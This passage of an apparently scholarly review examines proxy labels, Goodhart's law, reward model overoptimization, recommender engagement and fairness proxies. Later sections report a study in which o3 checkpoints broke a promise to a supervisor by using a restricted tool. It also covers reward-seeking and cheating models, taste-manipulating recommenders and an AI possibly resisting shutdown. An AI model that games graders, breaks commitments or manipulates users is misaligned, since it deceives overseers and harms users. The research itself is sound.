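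The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance. With all five alternatives pooled, three changed significantly:

- Affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which included a narrowing of 1.5 degrees in the gap between feelings toward the two parties.
- Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X.
- Users' ratings of their recent experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations.

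There was no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Even the fall in polarization was a mixed result, because people felt warmer toward the other party but cooler toward their own.

These effects are small, but they may understate what a platform could achieve, since the extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change what other people posted. The third result complicates the case against engagement, because adding news reduced polarization but also worsened users' experience. The alternative that pushed down outrage reduced polarization without a significant fall in users' ratings, so reducing polarization and satisfying users need not conflict. Still, a designer who replaces engagement with a social goal can't assume that users will be happier. The increase on X counts against the assumption that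 a platform's existing ranking already maximizes use.

### Inferring value from many signals

None of the alternatives in these experiments ranked posts by an estimate of what each user valued. Milli, Belli and Hardt proposed a way that a platform might produce such an estimate from the behavior it already records. They use one action with a clear meaning, which they call the anchor, to interpret the others. Their anchor was the "See less often" button on Twitter notifications, because they assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

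A simplified version of the calculation shows how an anchor helps. Let $V$ be 1 if the user values a notification and 0 if not, and let $A$ be 1 if the user presses the button. Suppose that people press it on a fraction $s$ of the notifications they don't value, whatever else they do. Then, among the notifications that got some reaction $B$,

$$P(V=1 \mid B=1) = 1 - \frac{P(A=1 \mid B=1)}{s}.$$

If $s$ is 2% and people press the button on 0.4% of the notifications they retweet, then they value 80% of what they retweet. The platform needs no survey, because a reaction is better evidence of value when complaints accompany it less often.

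The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about $s$. People often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. If they press the button on 2.4% of the notifications they click, the formula gives an impossible probability of −0.2. Letting $s$ differ between clicked and unclicked notifications fixes this. If people press the button on 6% of the unwanted notifications they click, the estimate becomes 0.6.

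The researchers ran into this problem when they fitted their full model to three days of data from millions of users. The table shows the estimated probability that a user values a notification, given one reaction to it, under three versions of the model. The researchers set negative estimates to zero.

| Reaction | All reactions independent, given value | Adds reactions that require others | Also lets clicks and opens affect the anchor |
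|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Open from the phone's home screen | 0 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watch a video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Before accounting for any reaction, the model assigns each notification a 50% chance of being valued. A click is therefore evidence against value in the second column of results and evidence for it in the third, even though both columns use the same data.

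The last model also captured combinations that a weighted sum would miss. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value (0.91) when it followed opening a notification from the home screen, but much weaker evidence (0.64) when it followed a click inside the app, because someone already using the app might have stayed anyway.

To find out how people behave when they don't value a notification, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with those its algorithm had chosen. Their estimates depend on the rough assumption that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They warn that the comparison can mislead if, for example, Twitter had trained the algorithm to attract clicks, since people would then click more for reasons unrelated to value. The order of the reactions is therefore more informative than the exact figures.

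The 0.93 probability for replies also calls for caution, because it is hard to reconcile with Epstein and colleagues' finding that people often reply to posts at odds with their values. The two studies cover different years and different parts of the platform, and they define value differently. A simpler explanation may be that the anchor captures annoyance more readily than regret, since someone enjoying an argument has no reason to press "See less often", even if they would later call the argument a waste of time.

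Milli, Belli and Hardt adopt the tests of construct validity that Jacobs and Wallach brought to fairness research, but report results for only one, which checks whether the reactions relate to value in the expected order. They do not judge the model by engagement, because a measure meant to differ from engagement should not have to reproduce it. They leave for later a test of whether the estimates predict what users say in surveys.

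### Surveys and the case for engagement

Platforms can also survey users directly, as YouTube does. Milli, Carroll and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can make users more likely to return. Platforms still rely mostly on engagement, partly because surveys try users' patience. A platform may have thousands of clicks from a person who has never answered a survey question, so it has far less data for predicting survey answers than for predicting clicks.

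To simulate a feed based on users' answers, the researchers took the twenty or so tweets that each participant had rated and picked the ten the person most wanted. These were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's selection. However, the new feed dropped attacks on the reader's own side while keeping about as many attacks on the other side, and most of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by political opponents. People may sincerely want a feed that favors their side, in which case a platform that followed their answers would produce one.

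Using hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets removed much of this problem. Half of the small pool of tweets came from the engagement algorithm, so the pool may have contained few civil posts from opponents. The result shows a risk of ranking by stated preferences, but not how large the risk would be on a platform with millions of posts. In an earlier study of Facebook, by contrast, ranking by what people said they wanted showed them less from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did.

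Asking users what they want is also unreliable because people tire of questions and may give the answer they think makes them look good. Someone who asks for documentaries but watches comedies might lack self-control, or might just like comedies. Granting a stated wish can also be harmful. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, ask whether a platform should ignore a request for dieting videos if it can infer that the user has an eating disorder. Refusing would replace the user's judgment with an outside standard of welfare, which somebody would have to choose.

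Engagement has reasonable defenders. It is plentiful, it is hard to fake for one's own benefit, and it requires the user to give up something, if only time. Participants in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, and in the X study, favorites and reposts matched people's values fairly well. Much of the measured harm comes from treating all reactions as signs of approval, and a platform can correct some of that by changing how much weight it gives each reaction, as Facebook did with the angry emoji. Purchases give online shops a stronger signal, because buying costs money. Heymann, Vasile and Rohde (2022), in *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems*, propose ranking products by the most that a shopper would be willing to pay. They could test this only on synthetic shoppers, since real ones do not reveal that amount.

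A platform that stopped using engagement altogether would still need an objective function. Stray, Halevy and colleagues make this point about critics who say only what recommender systems should avoid. A rule against false news, for example, does not determine which true stories to show. Most proposals therefore keep engagement and give more weight to users' survey answers where available. No experiment described here has tested such a mixture on real feeds for months and measured whether users considered themselves better off.

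### Changes in users' tastes

People's tastes depend partly on what they have seen, and a recommender system chooses much of that. The discussion so far has instead assumed that users have fixed preferences, which a platform measures well or badly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues examined the consequences of a recommender's influence on preferences in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022).

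The concern is greatest for systems that maximize engagement over a long period. Suppose a man with varied interests clicks on 30 of the 100 posts he sees each month. If he is shown conspiracy videos for a month, he clicks on only 20 that month but becomes a devotee and clicks on 60 every month afterward. A system that considers one month at a time will leave his interests alone. Over a year, however, he will click 360 times if his interests stay the same and 680 times if they change, so a system that maximizes the yearly total will change them if it can learn how. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the objective rewards changing users' tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy.

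Surveys do not solve the problem of recommenders changing users' tastes, because a user whose tastes have changed may sincerely rate the new videos highly. Carroll et al. suggest that before launching a recommender, developers train a model on past behavior to predict how it would change users' tastes. Developers would compare the prediction with a change they consider safe, such as how tastes would change without the system's interference, and penalize recommenders that departed too far from it. In simulations, this avoided manipulative behavior and still produced engagement. The simulations cannot show how often real platforms change users' tastes, and deciding which changes are safe still requires a judgment about users' welfare.

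The X experiment offers some evidence from real users. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Gauthier and colleagues also found that after the algorithm was turned off, people kept following the activist accounts they had discovered through it. The change in what people chose to see was small but lasting, and nothing in the experiment suggests that X's system was optimizing for it to gain later clicks.

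The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user. A chronological feed is the obvious candidate, but people who have spent years on the algorithmic feed will still see largely posts from accounts that the algorithm helped them find, which complicates this remedy.

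## What happens when a proxy is optimized harder

In the invented example of the man who came to like conspiracy videos, a recommender that maximized clicks over a month did not change his interests, while one that maximized clicks over a year did. Both used clicks as the proxy label, but the second did more damage because it optimized for them further.

Optimization pressure on a proxy increases when a system chooses among more candidates, trains for longer or applies a stricter cutoff. More pressure raises the proxy, but whether it also raises the target depends on why the two differ. People often confuse two cases. If the proxy contains random error, more pressure usually helps the target, but if the proxy leaves out something that competes for the same resources, more pressure eventually does harm.

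### Random error in the proxy

Suppose a company hires one applicant by test score. The target $Y^*$ is ability, and the score is $Y = Y^* + \xi$, where $\xi$ is luck on the day and has nothing to do with ability. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive how able an applicant with a given score is likely to be. If ability and luck both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero, then

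$$E[Y^* \mid Y = y] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y^*)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y^*) + \operatorname{Var}(\xi)}\, y.$$

When both variances are 1, the fraction is one half, so an applicant who scores 4 has an expected ability of 2, and one who scores 6 has an expected ability of 3. The company should still hire the higher scorer, but the amount by which expected ability falls short of the score grows with the score.

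*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the kind of proxy failure that seems easiest to beat, because someone who knows how large the errors are can discount the scores. The discount corrects the company's expectations, but it can change which applicant ranks first only if some applicants' scores contain more error than others'.

All this assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, as they are when errors follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that the test measures ability exactly, except that a software fault adds a huge random number to one score in 1,000. The table gives the average ability of the top scorer in each case.

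| Applicants | Normal errors | Rare, huge faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With ten applicants, the company will probably see no faulty scores, but with 10,000, the top scorer almost certainly has one. Someone with a faulty score is on average no more able than a person picked at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of selecting harder on a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. With normal errors, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates falls toward zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law, which makes enormous values much less rare, and their tail is thicker than the goal's, that correlation can turn negative, and further selection is then harmful. By their rough rule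 for such errors, even a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal may be unsafe for choosing any group smaller than the top 14%. If large errors are also most common among the worst candidates, there is no limit to how bad the selected ones can be. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on the goal.

### Something missing from the proxy

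Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between a subject that the state tests, which gets $a$ hours, and one that it does not, which gets $b$. The true value of these hours to the pupils is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, so each extra hour on a subject adds less than the one before. The school judges the teacher only by $a$.

If the teacher starts with two hours on the tested subject, the value is 4.24. Moving to five hours raises it to 4.47, the highest possible. At eight hours it is back to 4.24, and at ten it is 3.16. The proxy rises throughout. It measures $a$ perfectly, so it contains no error that the school could discount. The harm comes from the hours the teacher takes from the other subject.

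*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) generalizes this. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and their utility $U(s)$ in state $s$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. A cost function $C(s)$ also rises with every attribute, and only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are feasible, which represents limited resources. Each attribute has a lower bound. The person gives a robot, which stands for any AI system, a proxy that rises with some of the attributes but ignores at least one. The robot then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

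Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. Otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase a measured one, and raise the proxy further. This isn't necessarily a disaster by itself, because an attribute's lowest possible level may be tolerable.

The main theorem identifies when the loss has no limit. The condition is that for any utility level $u$, the states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that either violates the constraint $C(s) \le 0$ or has utility below $u$. If this condition holds and a missing attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is. If the condition fails, some incomplete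 proxy avoids this result.

The argument starts with the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$. This set is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy value. From that state, the robot can still reduce an attribute missing from the proxy and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy value than anything in the set, so its utility must be below $u$. A robot that keeps raising the proxy will eventually pass the highest value in the set, and from then on utility stays below $u$. The argument works for any optimization method. In the teacher's case, the loss stops at 3.16 because teaching hours can't go below zero.

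Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Five units of each would give a total of 20. If no attribute can be negative, a system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality gives each about 7.1 units and the others nothing, for a total of 14.1. The numbers do not come from a real platform.

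### Remedies in the model

One remedy is to hold every missing attribute constant while the robot works. Any increase in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy assigns the measured attributes the same value the person does. But this can be too restrictive. The teacher has no spare hours, so holding the untested subject constant would prevent any change. It is also hard to hold an attribute constant if nobody has listed it.

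People can also revise the proxy as the robot works, using what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, the utility that a little more of an attribute adds relative to the resources it uses. When the teacher spends two hours on the tested subject, a little more time there adds value at a rate of 0.35 per hour, compared with 0.18 for the other subject. Judging the teacher by the tested subject is therefore safe for now, but the school should change the measure at five hours, when the rates are equal. A proxy made of the most sensitive attributes guarantees improvement near the current state, provided that the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. If it could waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of something unmeasured for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

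A combination of the two remedies guarantees the best outcome, though neither does alone. If people repeatedly give the robot the most and least sensitive attributes to trade off, and hold the rest constant, the process converges on the best feasible state.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its sensitivity. People use proxies because they cannot do that.

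### When people end up worse off than they started

Neth also argues that the compactness condition does not capture what goes wrong. It is too weak because it implies severe harm only if a missing attribute can fall far enough, which may be impossible. In Neth's example with two goods, happiness and beauty, the condition holds, but a system that maximizes only happiness raises total value from 4 to about 4.25. The condition is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can still do harm when there is such a limit.

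Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state has some missing attribute above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then cannot produce the best outcome, because it drives all the missing attributes to their minimum. *Actual Balance*, a stronger condition, holds if some missing attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing would.

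The teacher who starts with two tested hours meets both conditions, since value falls from 4.24 to 3.16. A teacher who starts with no tested hours meets only the first. In that case, value starts and ends at 3.16, so maximizing the proxy misses the best outcome but leaves the pupils no worse off than at the start.

These results describe the long run and do not predict how soon harm begins. Neth therefore suggests "chill optimization", which means pursuing the best available proxy, stopping when things get worse, and looking for a better one. This requires far less measurement than the remedies above, but somebody still has to notice the decline, and harm may appear late or have another cause. An AI system might also resist being switched off.

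### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures by mechanism. The table applies its categories to the school that used absences to find struggling pupils.

| Variant | How the measure stops tracking the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses large errors | Some of the most absent pupils just had flu twice |
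| Extremal | Selection reaches unusual cases where the old relationship fails | A pupil who misses 90 days is a film actor with a private tutor |
| Causal | The people using the measure intervene and change its relationship to the goal | The school collects absent pupils by minibus, and they struggle as much as before |
| Adversarial | Other people respond to the measure for their own ends | Parents keep a thriving child at home to get free tutoring |

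The hiring example with normal errors is purely regressional. Gao and colleagues link the case of a missing attribute to the extremal variant, because the proxy is reliable over an ordinary range but not beyond it. The variants often occur together. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) examines them in real cases and argues that the online environment and current business practices make such failures worse.

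Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the relationship between proxy and goal that optimization *causes*. A label that was wrong before anyone used it falls outside this definition.

### Measurements on language models

Developers of language models cannot pay people to grade every answer, so they collect a sample of people's judgments about which of two answers is better and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. They then optimize the language model to get high scores from the reward model, using these scores as a proxy for people's judgments.

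Gao and colleagues measured how far this can go before it does harm. Human judgments were too expensive for the purpose, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, played the part of the people. Its preferences supplied the training data for smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers optimized against each proxy, either with reinforcement learning or by generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-$n$. As optimization increased, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$ it followed

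$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of answers has changed. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more training data delayed or reduced the harm.

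Normally distributed random error cannot explain the fall, because the expected target always rises with the score under the formula for the hiring example. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to favor length and keep rewarding it after it stops helping. The experiment does not capture the further gap between what people approve and what they intend. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

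*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) proves that under best-of-$n$ and similar methods, the true reward has at most one turning point as the proxy is optimized harder. It may rise and then fall, but it may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The shape depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the answers that optimization favors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that even some errors that change the ranking are harmless or helpful in training.

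More data can raise the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They conclude that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, the proxy has no more information to offer, and further optimization risks exploiting its mistakes. If the formula held exactly, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the best result by only about 40%. It fitted the data far better than growth in proportion to $M$, although for the smallest proxies the researchers could not distinguish it from growth in proportion to $\log M$.

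Over-optimization also occurs when a language model grades answers against a written checklist. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained a model on medical questions with a weaker judge and checked its progress on a separate benchmark with a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Leaving out a random half of the checklist at each training step reduced this fall to 16.4 points. The stronger judge is also a proxy, but a constant bias in it could not have made its scores fall while the weaker judge's rose.

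In the legal experiment of *Better Call Reward* (2026), measured accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.440 to 0.333 across early checkpoints while the proxy reward rose. By the end of training, answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The early figures come from only 84 test questions, but accuracy also fell steeply on a larger test after training.

Optimizing a proxy can also cause harm while the true score rises. In the robot experiments in *CriticHack* (2026), optimizing against a learned reward could make a robot complete its task more often but also pick up the wrong object more often. A developer who tracked only the overall success rate would have missed the increase in wrong pickups.

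### Healthcare costs, arrests and engagement

The racial gap in healthcare costs fits neither the noise model nor the theorem. Some variation in cost is random, such as the bill for a broken leg, but lower spending on equally sick Black patients is a systematic error. The hospital's algorithm also predicted costs rather than acting to raise them, and its predictions were a biased measure of need from the start. If clinics had ordered unnecessary tests to get their patients into the program, that would have been an adversarial Goodhart effect, but the study's findings do not depend on such behavior.

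A stricter cutoff can widen the relative gap between groups even when the label's error stays the same. Suppose that health need follows a standard normal distribution in two groups, and that the label matches need in the first group but understates it by half a standard deviation in the second. If a program accepts everyone whose label is above 0, it accepts 50% of the first group and 31% of the second. If it accepts only those above 2, it accepts 2.3% and 0.6%. The ratio between the groups' acceptance rates grows from 1.6 to 3.7.

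Arrest records combine a static failure with a dynamic one. Uneven recording skews a model's predictions before they influence any patrols. Once the predictions direct patrols, the failure resembles the causal variant, because the police act on a measure that their own actions change. This failure does not require optimization. In the urn model of Ensign and colleagues, one neighborhood ends up with every patrol even though the city is not trying to maximize anything.

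Engagement fits the theory best. A platform chooses a few posts from thousands, users' time is limited, and posts that get replies displace others that users might value more. Clicks also contain random error, and publishers write misleading headlines to attract them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang add that tests on fixed datasets are a poor guide to a recommender's safety because they cannot show how the system will change its users after launch.

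The fit is still mostly theoretical. To find the peak, researchers would have to increase the pressure on engagement step by step and measure users' welfare each time. The Twitter audit compared only two feeds, so it cannot show which side of the peak the platform was on. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulated people who cooperate with or cheat their contacts. Recommenders trained to maximize engagement generally left people worse off than those trained to promote cooperation, "but not always". In the simulation, engagement meant replacing a contact, which people did when that contact cheated, so a recommender could increase engagement by introducing them to more cheats.

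This difference affects which remedy works. A platform that has passed the peak can help its users by optimizing engagement less. The hospital could not have helped its patients this way, because a cost model trained for less time would still have predicted cost, only less accurately.

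## Whether a proxy label failure is outer misalignment

The hospital algorithm fits the definition of outer misalignment because its stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but its developers trained it to predict cost. If an insurer used the same model to forecast bills, there would be no mismatch. Whether a bad proxy label counts as outer misalignment therefore depends on whose goal the model is compared with, and fairness and alignment researchers tend to consider different people's goals. The table compares how the two fields usually describe the problem.

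| | Proxy label failure in fairness research | Outer misalignment in alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| What is misspecified | The recorded label, such as cost or arrests | The objective, such as a reward, including anything it leaves out |
| Whose aim counts | The organization's, and often also that of the people it judges | The designers' |
| Who is harmed | Often one group more than others | Users or, in the gravest scenarios, everyone |
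| What the system can do | Score or rank people, while someone else acts on the result | Often act by itself, sometimes in ways that affect its own reward |
| How the failure shows | Errors fall unevenly once someone measures the target | The reward rises while the real goal stalls or gets worse |
| Standard repair | A different label, better data or a decision not to build the system | Better feedback, limits on optimization and tests in new situations |

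The descriptions agree most closely on what is misspecified. They differ more on how the failure appears, because fairness researchers look for errors that an average would hide. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative before training, as if a hospital had recorded some sick patients as healthy. This especially affected the models' ability to identify positive cases in that group. Even weak label bias could have a sizable effect on fairness, and label bias did considerably more damage than underrepresenting the group in the data. The gold-model experiments in the previous section tracked an average score, which would not reveal such a failure.

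### LaCroix's three axes

LaCroix argues directly for treating the two problems as one. He starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal (such as an employer) delegates work to an agent (such as an employee) who may have different aims or know things the principal does not. In his version, the AI system is the agent and the people it serves or affects are the principals. Misalignment can then arise along three axes.

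The *objectives axis* is about how well the system's objective function captures what the principal wants. LaCroix writes that it "corresponds roughly" to outer alignment, and his main example is predictive policing. The stated goal is to reduce crime, but the system instead predicts where crime will occur, and it learns to do so from arrests, which measure police activity better than they measure crime. Perfect crime records would remove the need to use arrests, but the places with the most crime might still not be the places where an extra patrol would prevent the most.

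The *information axis* covers what people can observe and verify. A hospital that buys a commercial risk score may be unable to inspect how it works, and a developer may be unable to tell from test results what a model has learned. LaCroix links this axis to inner alignment, but the link is loose because a model could have the wrong goal even if everyone could see that it did.

The *principals axis* is about whose interests count. LaCroix divides people into shareholders, who build, deploy, use or profit from a system, and stakeholders, whom it affects. The groups overlap, but he expects the most serious misalignment where they are distinct.

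Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on another, and in practice the axes interact. For example, flawed arrest records most affect residents of heavily patrolled neighborhoods, who also have the least power to correct them.

There is a strong argument that the two problems are the same on the objectives axis. A model trained on arrests gets no data on crimes that police missed, just as a chatbot trained on ratings gets no data on what raters would have said with more time or knowledge.

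LaCroix also argues that for sufficiently complex goals, nobody can measure the degree of misalignment even in principle. If people had a reliable measure of the gap between the objective and the goal, they could use it to build a better objective. The healthcare study supports part of this argument, since the researchers measured the gap using chronic conditions and then trained a model to predict them. But the study also shows that an imperfect measure can reveal that one label is worse than another. The researchers did not need a complete account of medical need to find that cost understated it for Black patients.

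### Whose aim counts

A system that maximizes engagement may have the objective that the platform's owners want. If they care only about advertising revenue, and engagement brings in that revenue, then the system is not outer-misaligned by the usual definition, even if users regret the time they spend on the platform.

Many writers call such a system misaligned anyway. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, explain this by distinguishing three meanings of alignment. In the first, a system is aligned if it reliably does the task its developers or users set. In the second, it is misaligned if its use creates or worsens harmful social trends. The third concerns future systems that might pursue undesirable goals and escape human control. A recommender that maximizes clicks for a company that wants clicks is aligned in the first sense but may be misaligned in the second.

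Fairness cases often fit the usual definition badly for the same reason, since the people a system judges seldom designed it or chose its objective. If a police chief is under pressure to increase arrests, a forecast of where officers will make them would serve the chief well, even if patrols would prevent more crime elsewhere. Calling the forecast outer-misaligned would require judging it by the residents' aim of preventing crime instead of the chief's aim.

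Some fairness concerns remain even when the label is perfect. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) summarizes an argument by Kasy and Abebe that treating people equally when they have the same "merit", as the decision-maker defines it, can reinforce existing inequality. For example, a bank that predicts repayment without error might refuse applicants with no savings because they would default after a broken boiler or a month out of work. The bank's label is its target, so it has neither a proxy problem nor outer misalignment, but its decisions may still widen the gap between rich and poor.

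LaCroix treats alignment as relative to particular people, so an engagement ranking can be aligned with a platform's owners and misaligned with its users. This describes the conflict accurately, but it also means almost any system is misaligned with somebody, so a critic has to say whose aim should count and why. LaCroix's two groups do not settle that question for platforms, because he lists companies and end users together as shareholders, even though they are on opposite sides of the dispute over engagement.

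A critic also has to say when the aim was fixed. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that people can easily reconstruct an intention after something goes wrong, so almost any harm can be called "unintended". He proposes judging a system against a target fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known at the time. The hospital algorithm can be judged this way because its purpose was on record. So can Facebook's 2018 ranking, which the company presented as a way to encourage meaningful interactions. A platform that had promised only to maximize viewing time would meet its own standard by doing so, whatever harm resulted. However, companies can announce aims they do not hold, so the test works best when there is other evidence of what they wanted, such as which results they rewarded or which products they withdrew.

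### Scores and agents

The main technical objection to equating the two problems is that a risk score takes no action to increase its own value. A capable agent might find ways to raise its measure that the designers never considered, or learn to pursue the measure itself. One contributor to *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* argues that AI systems that are not well described as pursuing goals probably pose no misalignment risk. On this view, the hospital's bad label was a serious problem, but not outer misalignment.

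*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training can produce this second behavior. The paper defines a reward-seeking model as one that represents its grader, the process that scores its output, and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model can be hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers intend, because graders usually reward the intended behavior.

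To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred a coding style $f$ and the developer preferred its opposite, $\neg f$. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The researchers then measured

$$\text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

the difference in how often the two copies used style $f$, where $G$ is the grader's preference and $D$ the developer's. The result is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the developer. If the documents only made the style more familiar, both copies would use it more and the difference would stay near zero.

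The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. The gap in the grader's favor tended to grow as training went on. In documents that set other authorities against each other, such as users and the developer, the gaps changed comparatively little.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a test of honesty in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but cannot complete its task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The late version was therefore more honest than the earlier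 one when it expected the grader to reward honesty, and much less honest when it expected the grader to reward finishing the task.

The trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The versions had no safety training, so the figures do not show how a released model would behave. A check on a different model supported the method. Outside researchers had trained that model to cheat on its tasks, and its gap was 86 percentage points in the grader's favor, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

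Reward-seeking can also make a bad proxy harder to correct. When a system has learned a bad proxy, developers usually add training examples in which the proxy and the real goal differ. The hospital's algorithm predicted cost but did not pursue it, so a model trained on a new label simply predicted that label. A reward-seeking model may score well on the new examples by correctly anticipating what they reward, while still pursuing whatever it expects a grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that training could then change the model's beliefs about the grader without changing its tendency to seek reward.

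This difference is real, but it does not show that the original mistakes differed. Developers may choose a poor objective for an agent or for a predictor that, like a bottle cap, pursues no goal. Only the agent can add to that mistake by learning to pursue reward. People can also act on a score that cannot act by itself, as police do when their patrols follow a crime forecast and produce the next arrest records.

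The contributor who excludes systems without goals also defines outer alignment as requiring only that outcomes would be good enough if the *actual* system did as well on its reward as its abilities allow. An objective may therefore be safe for a weak system and unsafe for a strong one. For example, clicks become a worse objective once a recommender can change people's tastes, but cost fails as a measure of need even for a system that can only predict.

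Jha and colleagues make a related distinction between harm from incompetence, in which they include predictive policing, and harm from misdirected competence, in which they include an AI takeover. But the right category for predictive policing depends on how one describes the task. A model may be poor at predicting crime and excellent at predicting arrests. If its task is described as predicting arrests, the model is competent at the wrong thing, as in the takeover scenario, though it has far less power to do harm.

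### Institutions and power

Many fairness researchers would begin with who gets to choose the objective function, rather than with the function itself. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects that choice to who owns and controls the data and the algorithms. On this account, the cost label was a symptom of unequal spending and of who controlled the algorithm, and replacing the label would not change either of these.

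Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, make a similar complaint about alignment research. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values, relying heavily on preferences instead. They argue that the field concentrates on reward functions and neglects the institutions that deploy a system, how people use it, and whose values it should follow. Their sample came from papers that cite four well-known works on training models with human preferences, so it probably overstates how much alignment research as a whole depends on preferences. The sampling is less likely to explain the missing definitions, because the researchers kept only papers that treated values as a central concern.

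One reply is that the objective function has effects of its own. In the care program experiment, a new label removed most of the measured disparity without changing who owned the data or who could see a doctor. Institutions can explain why an organization chose a bad proxy, but the model misses particular patients because of the proxy itself.

LaCroix accepts much of the institutional criticism but still uses the language of alignment. He assigns different institutions to each axis. Regulators and review boards can limit which objectives a company may use, audits and incident reports can inform outsiders, and public consultation can widen the set of people whose interests count. He adds that a fair procedure cannot by itself fix a bad proxy. Even if every patient agreed that the sickest should come first, the hospital would still need to discover that cost was a poor measure of sickness.

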